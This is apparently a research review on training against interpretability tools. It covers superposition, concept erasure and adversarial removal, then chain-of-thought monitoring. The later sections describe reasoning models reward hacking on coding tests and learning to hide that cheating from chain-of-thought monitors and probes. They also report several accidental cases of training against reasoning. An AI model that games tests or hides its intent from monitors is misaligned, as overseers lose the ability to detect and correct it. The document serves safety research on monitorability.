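Researchers can define some internal structures, such as an attention head that links verbs to their objects, much more exactly than they can define deception. They can suppress such a structure throughout training and check whether the network learns another way to do the same job. Sometimes it does so with almost no loss in performance, and sometimes it never fully recovers. The outcome depends largely on how many resources the alternative requires.

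### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In image classifiers, for example, one neuron may respond to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) favour an explanation called the *superposition* hypothesis, that a network represents more features (recognisable properties of its input) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that other features also use. The features interfere with one another, but usually only slightly, because most are absent from any given input.

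Superposition makes a network hard to interpret, because the activity of one neuron doesn't reveal which feature is present. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to discourage it by changing the activation function, the formula that an MLP layer applies to its neurons' inputs. Their *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a share of a fixed total, and the largest inputs get most of the total. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and receives a feature as a vector of magnitude 4. If the feature uses a single neuron, the vector is (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU reduces the 4 to 3.5. If the feature is spread evenly over four neurons, the vector is (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU reduces each 2 to 0.44. The concentrated feature keeps 89% of its strength and the spread one only 22%, which creates pressure during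 training to give important features their own neurons.

Suppressing superposition during training made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and performance fell more in larger models. This would be expected if superposition helps models perform well.

### How rescaling let superposition back in

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries and divides the results by their standard deviation. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size.

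They had added the LayerNorm to fix problems with the scale of the activations, but it also undoes much of what SoLU does. Multiplying a vector by a constant doesn't change its LayerNorm. In the example, LayerNorm turns the four weakened values of 0.44 into 1 and the four zeros into −1, exactly as it would have done with the original 2s. In general, SoLU divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

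LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The factor exp(x) still favours large inputs, so a spread feature keeps its full strength only when no single neuron is strongly active. If a fifth neuron, carrying a concentrated feature, has an input of 4 at the same time, SoLU outputs 0.17 for each of the spread feature's neurons and 2.5 for the fifth, and LayerNorm can't restore their original ratio.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this loophole let their models keep many features in superposition, as small activations that LayerNorm then enlarged. They examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was striking, although the sorting was informal and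 not blinded.

To measure the benefit, team members examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35% without it. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42% and 33%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models of that size, so SoLU accounted for only part of the improvement.

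This test looked only at strong activations, but the hidden features would be in the weak ones. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying this had made them more pessimistic about the measure. They also warned that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood everything. Even so, they considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons they previously could not.

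If the loophole explanation is right, the models learned to bypass SoLU. To an observer, this would look like obfuscation, although no one trained the models against the test. The recovery in performance is only circumstantial evidence for this explanation, since LayerNorm may also have made training easier for other reasons.

### Removing most of the connections

A stricter constraint gives a network fewer ways to compensate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

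The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. The quotation mark circuit had only nine connections.

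But the sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Some of this is due to inefficient training methods and hardware that handles sparse weights poorly, so the gap doesn't measure only the benefit of superposition. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the extra compute "terrible", but describes the method as a useful, straightforward way to be sure that no interfering connections remain.

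In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still often found concepts spread across a few neurons that also did other jobs, though to a much lesser degree than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that much wider models might do without it.

Researchers also dispute whether the models really use the small circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' actual computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights instead of whole circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, so the case for sparse training doesn't rest only on the extracted circuits.

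### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammar. One may link nouns to their adjectives, for example, and another verbs to their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this *syntactic attention structure*. In ordinary training it appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved at BLiMP, a test of whether it scores grammatical sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" above ungrammatical ones such as "These patients do respect himself".

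This order of events suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the specialised heads, but it doesn't prove it. Among 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j), where γ(i, j) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and j runs over the words that depend grammatically on word i, such as a noun's adjectives. αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ are the attention weights between the two words in each direction, and each maximum is over all heads and layers. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

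| Syntactic attention | Loss after 100,000 steps | Loss after 300,000 steps | Grammar after 100,000 steps | Grammar after 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

The suppressed model learned an alternative. Its loss began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, much earlier than in ordinary training, and for a while it outperformed both the ordinary model and the one with encouraged syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues think it relied on the general content of a long stretch of text instead of local grammar. It improved first at predicting words from longer contexts, and its attention depended less on the distance between words.

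This strategy only partly compensated. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the gap in loss narrowed from 0.25 to 0.21, and the gap in grammar did not narrow. The penalty counted only the strongest head in each direction, so the model could have avoided it by spreading the same attention thinly over many heads, or by passing information between two words through a third. If training found such routes, they did not restore the lost ability.

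The penalty may have suppressed more than grammar, because it discouraged attention between related words whatever the reason for that attention. Chen and colleagues accept that it could have affected something closely tied to syntactic attention. The model trained with encouraged syntactic attention had poor loss, which shows that a necessary structure can still do harm when training forces too much of it.

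### Brief suppression and lasting damage

Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps made the structure appear sooner and more sharply after the penalty ended than in ordinary training. The model also had a marginally lower loss at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues propose that grammatical heads normally keep other useful strategies from developing early in training, and that a short delay gives those strategies time to develop.

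Longer suppression had the opposite effect. Once a model had gone through the change at about 6,000 steps, removing the penalty no longer produced the sudden rise in syntactic attention. Models released from the penalty midway through that change were the worst. Those released later were less damaged overall, though their syntactic attention didn't recover either.

This resembles the lasting damage from blurred pictures, which researchers almost repaired by resetting a learning rate that had shrunk. A shrunken learning rate is a less likely cause here. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate steadily over a planned million steps, so at 100,000 steps it should still have been about 90% of its peak.

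### Hiding an attribute from a classifier

Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove information, such as the race of a tweet's author, rather than a mechanism. They placed a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so training pushes the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse. As the opening example showed, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to chance, but a new classifier could still partly recover the information.

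The same thing happened when the encoder's main task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. The adversaries' accuracy ended near 50%, but new classifiers predicted race with 63.1% accuracy (71.5% when the encoder was trained without an adversary), gender with 58.5% (60.1%) and age with 57.3% (59.4%).

Elazar and Goldberg then tried stronger adversaries. Training against five at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. Accuracy on the main task, sentiment, was 63.8%, compared with 67.4% without an adversary. With ten adversaries the encoder couldn't learn the main task, and with λ raised to 5 its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Larger adversaries didn't help remove information about race. Strengthening the adversaries therefore stopped the encoder from learning sentiment before it removed all the information about race.

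A fresh classifier can also mislead, so a held-out monitor needs new data as well as new weights. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, 2019) tested the classifiers for gender and age on other collections of text, and most did little better than guessing. On tweets by 100 new authors, the gender classifier scored 52.6%, which was not significantly above chance. But on the same tweets, a classifier for the encoder trained without an adversary scored only 50.9%. The original results for gender and age had therefore relied largely on accidental patterns in one dataset, and are weak evidence of what adversarial training hid. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg's race classifier had done even better on 166,000 new tweets, but these came from the same collection.

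### Erasing a concept without an adversary

Later methods of *concept erasure* replace the contest between encoder and adversary with a calculation. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to a vector x that removes its correlation with an attribute z. If z is known for every example, the new vector is

x′ = x − Σₓz Σzz⁺ (z − E[z])

Σₓz is the covariance of the vector with the attribute, Σzz⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the attribute's variance, and E[z] is the attribute's average. For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula makes the two groups' average vectors equal. A linear classifier trained in the usual way then does best by ignoring the vector, a property called *linear guardedness*. Researchers can apply the formula to the output of a finished encoder, so the encoder cannot adapt to it.

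But the attribute can survive in a nonlinear form. Suppose two activations a and b are each 1 or −1, and the attribute is present whenever they are equal. The activations average (0, 0) whether or not the attribute is present, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression cannot predict the attribute. Yet the product ab is 1 when the attribute is present and −1 when it is absent. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE, therefore also tests the erased vectors with nonlinear classifiers.

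Removing the nonlinear traces has been difficult. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes erasure by nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete and sometimes unstable. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several earlier methods on BERT's representations. Even after the best of these, classifiers could predict the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's method, Obliviator, transforms the representation in small steps to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that, in theory, reaches zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. It brought the accuracy of the strongest nonlinear classifier they tested close to chance. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports near-chance accuracy with a different method, and finds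 that the attribute became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

Because Obliviator works gradually, Akbari and colleagues could plot how far accuracy on the main task fell at each step. When Obliviator could use the labels for the main task, it erased race from tweets with little loss in predicting sentiment. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies caused a larger loss in predicting people's professions. The loss was only mild with representations from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model has tied gender and profession together, and is not necessarily inherent to the two.

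### Removed concepts that return

An erased concept may come back if training continues. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes pruning the neurons for a concept, such as the names of places, from small language models and then retraining the models. They relearned the concept, mostly in neurons that had represented similar concepts before the pruning. The paper suggests that these neurons were "primed" to represent the concept, so training had to change them only a little.

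Refusals also returned in Glass and colleagues' newer and larger models, whose fine-tuning data still contained a few refusals, so training favored restoring them. If nothing in the later data rewards a concept, its absence doesn't raise the training loss, and there is much less pressure for it to return.

### The cost of the alternative

The table compares these cases by what the network paid for its alternative.

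| What training suppressed | Alternative | Cost of the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, with SoLU alone | None that worked as well | Equivalent to a model 30–50% smaller | Clearer neurons, weaker model |
| Superposition, with SoLU and LayerNorm | Small activations that LayerNorm enlarges | Almost nothing | Clearer neurons, but probably hidden features |
| Superposition, with sparse weights | Sharing within small groups of neurons | 100–1,000 times the compute | Much smaller circuits |
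| Syntactic attention | Long-range context | 0.21 higher loss, 13 points lower on grammar | Partial compensation |
| Race in tweets, with one adversary | Traces the adversary doesn't read | 2.7 points of accuracy on sentiment | Partly removed, partly hidden |

As in the earlier network with two paths, suppression fails when the network can easily perform the same function in a form that the intervention doesn't affect. The outcome also depends on how much losing the function would hurt performance. A network is most likely to work around the intervention when losing the function would hurt a lot and the alternative is easy, as with SoLU and LayerNorm. When losing the function would hurt a lot but the alternative is hard, as with syntactic attention, the network gets worse at its task. When the function contributes little to performance, training puts little pressure on the network to preserve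 it, and the suppression may succeed.

Before training a large model, researchers could estimate how much suppressing a structure would reduce its performance. For information in a finished representation, Akbari and colleagues' curves show how much accuracy falls as an attribute is removed. For a mechanism, researchers could train small models with the mechanism blocked as completely as possible and measure the increase in loss.

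The second drawback is harder to measure because it depends on routes that researchers may not have thought of. If they suspect a particular route, they can train one model with it open and another with it closed, as Elhage and colleagues in effect did by adding the LayerNorm. If performance recovers with the route open, they should look there for the suppressed structure. Before pruning a concept, they could search for neurons that already represent similar concepts.

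Researchers could test a monitor by freezing the model and training a small added module to lower the monitor's reading while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. If the module succeeds easily, the monitor is easy to evade, and a low reading after training would mean little. If it fails, a longer search or a different module might still succeed.

Such trials must also run long enough and cover several model sizes. A trial of the syntactic penalty that stopped soon after 6,000 steps would have ended with the suppressed model ahead, long before its failure at grammar became apparent. Similarly, testing SoLU only on small models would have made it look better than it was. In larger models, it did more harm without LayerNorm and made fewer neurons interpretable with it.

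## What happens when written reasoning is penalised?

A language model writes its chain of thought in ordinary text, so a monitor can read it without any tool for decoding activations. Developers read it to catch reward hacking. If they also penalise the model for writing about reward hacking there, it may stop hacking, or it may continue without mentioning it.

### Why written reasoning can reveal cheating

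A reasoning model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written is part of the input for the next token. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory on a long task. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. To cheat, it may need to notice how the tests work, think of a way around them and plan the code. If it can't do all of this in a single forward pass, it has to write some of it down, where a monitor can read it.

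OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind it, adds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

But a chain of thought is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) put pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" to models separately. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% in models in public use, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring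 written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that changes in training could easily undermine this monitoring.

A penalty on the reasoning is one such change. Let c be the chain of thought, y the answer or program that follows it, r(y) the reward for the task and m(c) the monitor's reading. The model then earns

R = r(y) − λm(c)

If a model can write two different texts before the same cheat, and only one of them triggers the monitor, the penalty favours the other text and leaves the reward for cheating unchanged. Training reduces the cheating itself only if the model can't easily cheat without writing about it, or if honest work earns more reward.

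### OpenAI's coding experiment

In March 2025, OpenAI published the paper that shaped the debate, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on coding tasks, rewarding it for passing tests, and the model found ways to pass without solving the task. A second model, GPT-4o, read its chain of thought and flagged attempts to cheat. Although GPT-4o was weaker than the model it monitored, it caught 95% of the most widespread cheats when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

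Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a small amount of training, the models became more capable and better behaved, as intended. More training led to obfuscation, in the sense used for earlier cases. The models still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor no longer detected most of it because their chains of thought had stopped revealing the intent.

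The cheats were visible in the code, so the experiment could measure cheating separately from what the monitor detected. Researchers who relied on the monitor alone would have concluded that cheating was falling steadily. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on chains of thought, even if models perform somewhat worse as a result. In the same month, Mowshowitz proposed his rule against training on interpretability techniques.

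### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google reported a similar effect from a mistake. A training run had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
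|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks rose by the same 26% as these features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks then rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only mentioned hacks would have shown a modest improvement even though the total rose. The fall in hacking-related words makes the loss to a careful reader look larger than it is, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end were still mentioned in some way.

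In a similar Google run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased the hacking, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to hack more as training goes on. Dragan and Popa (2026) present the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

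### Weak pressure in released models

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes in training models they released. At OpenAI, some of the models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning could see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no clear damage, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined its evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

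Two findings were reassuring. Showing graders the reasoning changed their judgments about as often as slightly changing their prompts did. OpenAI's standard measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected.

Redwood Research judged that this removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model occasionally wrote that it wanted power, and the grader penalised it only then, the model could learn to leave such statements out while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance of something like this at about 3%. If it had happened, the reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to do damage, but the developers would have lost an early sign that the model had bad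 goals.

It is hard to rule this out just because a small share of attempts was involved. Access to the reasoning could have changed 1% of the affected grades without OpenAI's comparison detecting it. That is only 0.015% of all attempts, but reinforcement learning is done at such a large scale that Redwood thinks even this fraction could exceed the training in almost all published experiments on the question. In its own experiments, OpenAI mostly applied pressure to more samples than the accidents did and still found little change in the properties it tested, though other properties might change faster.

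Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a wider accident, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Exposure creates pressure only to the extent that the reasoning changes the reward, so 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes affected and doesn't measure how strong the effect was.

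### Spillover from answers to reasoning

Even if developers hide the reasoning from every grader, pressure on the answers can still change it. Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, describe two ways this happens. Both follow from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. In the simplest version, the model's weights move in the direction

R · [∇ log p(c) + ∇ log p(y given c)]

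where R is now the task reward minus a penalty based only on the answer y. The first term makes the whole chain of thought more or less likely, according to how well the answer scored. Suppose a model's answers look innocent 90% of the time after innocent-looking reasoning, but only 40% of the time after reasoning that mentions a hack. Innocent-looking reasoning then earns more on average, and training makes it more common, although no grader has read a word of it.

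The second term concerns the answer, but the same weights also produce the reasoning, so a model that learns to leave hacks out of its answers may learn to leave them out of everything it writes.

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each. For the first, they applied the penalty on the answer only to the answer's tokens:

r(y) ∇ log p(c) + (r(y) − λm(y)) ∇ log p(y given c)

The first remedy still gives the reasoning credit for success at the task, but no longer for making the answer look innocent. The second uses separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, so that habits learned in one can't spread to the other through shared weights. The remedies gave a better trade-off between monitorability and performance than ordinary training. They can't protect the reasoning from every kind of pressure, since the task reward still acts on it.

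Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover has affected the monitorability of OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading of their chains of thought has. It says the same about training new models on text from older ones, which may pass on habits the older models acquired. A rule against grading the chain of thought is therefore not enough to keep it readable.

### How readability changes without a penalty

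OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines the other stages of training. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and *controllability*, which is how well it can control what its chain of thought shows. A high score on either is a bad sign, because the model depends less on the text or can shape it more.

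Different stages of training affect the two measures, unwritten reasoning and controllability. Unwritten reasoning improves as perplexity falls during pretraining, the first and largest stage, when the model learns to predict text. Some changes to the architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect that as models become more intelligent, they will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

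The link with pretraining is plausible because a model gets only one forward pass per token, so predicting difficult text better often requires working out more within that pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a model's perplexity correlates strongly with what it can later do without written reasoning. The post also points to architecture, since GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything.

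The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models did somewhat better, but controllability fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The November result shows only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so the two results may reflect different models or training methods. Controllability also varies between companies' models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, which nobody knew when it was released because the test did not exist yet.

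Reinforcement learning can make reasoning harder to read in another way. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines why chains of thought sometimes fill with strange or seemingly nonsensical language. In the training it studies, the reward depends on whether a program can verify the answer. A model gets the same reward for a right answer whether its reasoning is strange or readable, so the reward doesn't limit how far the language can drift. Supervised fine-tuning does, because the model learns to imitate example texts. In experiments, the drift arose on tasks that were new to the model and required behaviour it couldn't draw from its earlier training. The paper also proves that no constraint can limit the drift without also limiting the expected reward.

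*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A fall in monitorability during a training run therefore does not prove that a penalty caused it, so experiments need a comparison run like Google's.

These trends also affect how a model will respond to a penalty. In the earlier toy network with two paths, a penalty on one path did little when the other was easy to use. Here the penalised path is reasoning in text and the other is reasoning in activations. As pretraining improves reasoning in activations, a model can more easily cheat without writing it down. A penalty that reduced cheating in an older model might only stop a newer one from writing about it.

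### When the penalty reduces cheating itself

Baker and colleagues' results show that, with a small amount of training, a penalty on reasoning can reduce cheating. A simple model of selection shows how more training could reverse this. Suppose a network does honest work on 69.9% of attempts, cheats openly on 30% and cheats without mentioning it on 0.1%. Under the penalty, open cheating receives the least reward and unmentioned cheating the most. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the ratio of honest work to open cheating by 1.5, and the ratio of unmentioned cheating to open cheating by 2.

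| Rounds of training | Honest work | Open cheating | Unmentioned cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 94.1% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 68.9% | 0.0% | 31.1% |
| 30 | 11.1% | 0.0% | 88.9% |

After 10 rounds, actual cheating has fallen from about 30% to 3%, but after 20 rounds it is back above its original level. The monitor's reading falls throughout, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. In a real run, someone would have to check the work itself on a sample of tasks.

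Cheating that the written reasoning doesn't mention spreads here only because it earns more reward than honest work, and the same is true of cheats that a probe misses. This may be a reason for caution about coding experiments in particular, where the honest solution can be hard to find and a cheat can work on almost every task.

Developers can also use a monitor's verdict to choose which weights an attempt updates, instead of penalising the attempt. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with a form of gradient routing, the method described earlier. They add a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, the attempt keeps its full reward but updates only the adapter. After training, they remove the adapter.

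Removing the adapter also prevented hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. This is probably because the adapter supplies the cheating during training, much as a steering vector supplies a trait, so the other weights have less need to learn it. The model also gains nothing by avoiding the monitor, since being flagged doesn't lower the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) compares this method with reward penalties in models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Models trained with the penalties learned to hack undetected, while removing the adapter reduced or stopped the hacking and kept the improvement on the intended task. The monitors in these experiments were simple, and the method remains unproven in reinforcement learning of much larger models.

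Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, apply pressure to the reasoning but reward something different. Their extra stage of training rewards chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output. The standard measure for this is *mutual information*:

I = average of log₂ [ p(y given c) / p(y) ]

The mutual information between the reasoning c and the output y measures how much a reader learns about y from c. If a model cheats on half of its attempts and the reasoning always reveals which ones, it is 1 bit. If a reader can use the reasoning to guess correctly 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if the text is the same either way, it is 0. Writing the same innocent-looking text before every answer, whether or not the model cheats, therefore scores badly on this measure but well under an ordinary penalty.

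They tested this on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, one of which had learned to hide its behaviour from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe answers. This improves the detection of bad behaviour, but a developer would still need another way to reduce the behaviour itself. Text can carry information that people can't read, but the monitors' improvement suggests that at least some of the added information was readable.

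### Whether the result extends to activations

Baker and colleagues' experiment, which critics of training on internals often cite, penalised the chain of thought rather than activations. Such a penalty directly changes which texts the model is likely to write, whereas including a probe's score in the reward affects activations only indirectly. Activations may therefore be harder to obfuscate than written reasoning. But it may be just as easy for the model to find texts that mislead the probe, in which case the difference would give little protection.

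A direct comparison would train three copies of one model on the same coding tasks, chosen so that the finished code reveals every cheat. One copy would receive no penalty, one a penalty from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and one a penalty from a probe. The monitor and the probe should start with equal error rates, and their penalties should be equally large. After training, researchers would count the cheats in the code and check how many the monitor, the original probe and a new probe trained on fresh examples each detect.

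If the copy trained against the probe cheated as much as the copy trained against the text monitor, and its own monitor flagged it as rarely, Baker and colleagues' result would extend to probes used this way. If it cheated much less, the result would depend on the penalty acting on text. The researchers could also run each copy's finished texts through the original model and compare the probe's scores on the same text in both models. Different scores would show that the activations had changed, while equal scores would mean that the trained copy had evaded the probe through its choice of text.

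Developers could also test a new probe on the copy trained against the text monitor. If the probe still recognised cheats that the copy's written reasoning no longer mentions, the penalty would have made the reasoning less informative without hiding the cheating from the probe. Repeating the comparison on tasks that the model can solve without writing anything, and on tasks that it can't, would show how far the result depends on the model's capacity for unwritten reasoning.

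## What happens when a probe's score enters the reward?

A penalty based on a probe can change the activations behind a text without changing the text itself. How the probe's score enters the calculation determines whether training changes those activations directly.

### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose a model with weights θ gives the answer y with probability π(y), and a probe reads the activations z that the model computes on that answer. Let p(z) be the probe's score, which is high for cheating. The reward is

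R(y) = r(y) − λp(z)

where r(y) is the reward for the task and λ sets the size of the penalty. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. The weights affect π(y), because they determine which answers are likely, and they affect R(y), because they determine the activations. By the product rule,

∇J = Σ [ R(y) ∇π(y) + π(y) ∇R(y) ]

The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of its logarithm, and the task reward r(y) depends only on the text of the answer. The sum is therefore an average over answers sampled from the model:

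∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ] − λ E[ ∇p(z) ]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general form of this equation. The first term applies indirect pressure by making answers with a high reward more likely. The second term applies direct pressure by holding the answer fixed and changing the activations to lower the probe's score on it.

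Policy-gradient methods, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning, compute only the first term. They require a reward for each sampled answer but not the gradient of that reward, so it can come from a test suite or a human rater. When the reward comes from a probe, they use the score in the same way and omit the second term.

A small example shows how much the second term can matter. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts. A cheat earns 1 minus the probe's score p, which starts at 0.9, and honest work earns 0.5 on average. Training can change p and the log-odds of cheating, u. If c is the probability of cheating, the gradients are

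dJ/du = c(1 − c)(0.5 − p) = −0.1

dJ/dp = −c = −0.5

The full gradient pushes five times as hard on the probe's score as on the cheating. If training follows it in small steps, cheating falls only from 50% to 49% before the score drops below 0.5. Cheating then earns more reward than honest work, so it becomes more common. Without the second term, the score stays at 0.9 and the cheating dies out. In a real model, the score wouldn't change this freely, and some cheats would have low scores from the start.

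### Direct pressure on activations

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tracked how activations change when training penalizes them directly. They trained an image model, DINOv2, to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. Without a penalty, the model relied on the background, and its accuracy was only 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

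They then penalised the influence of the background's direction on the model's output. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the model moved the background information to another direction. When they recalculated the direction every 100 steps, the penalty could follow the information, and accuracy on the worst combination reached 93–97.7% with penalties at the last layer.

Recalculating the direction resembles retraining a probe, which Nanda worried could leave a concept in a form no probe can read. Under some of these penalties, even a new nonlinear probe could no longer find the background at the last layer. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped representing it there, because the probe was more powerful than the part of the model that used those activations. This reasoning doesn't work at earlier layers, where more of the model is still to come. When they applied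 the erasure formula LEACE at an intermediate layer, linear probes there did at best slightly better than guessing, but linear probes worked again within two layers.

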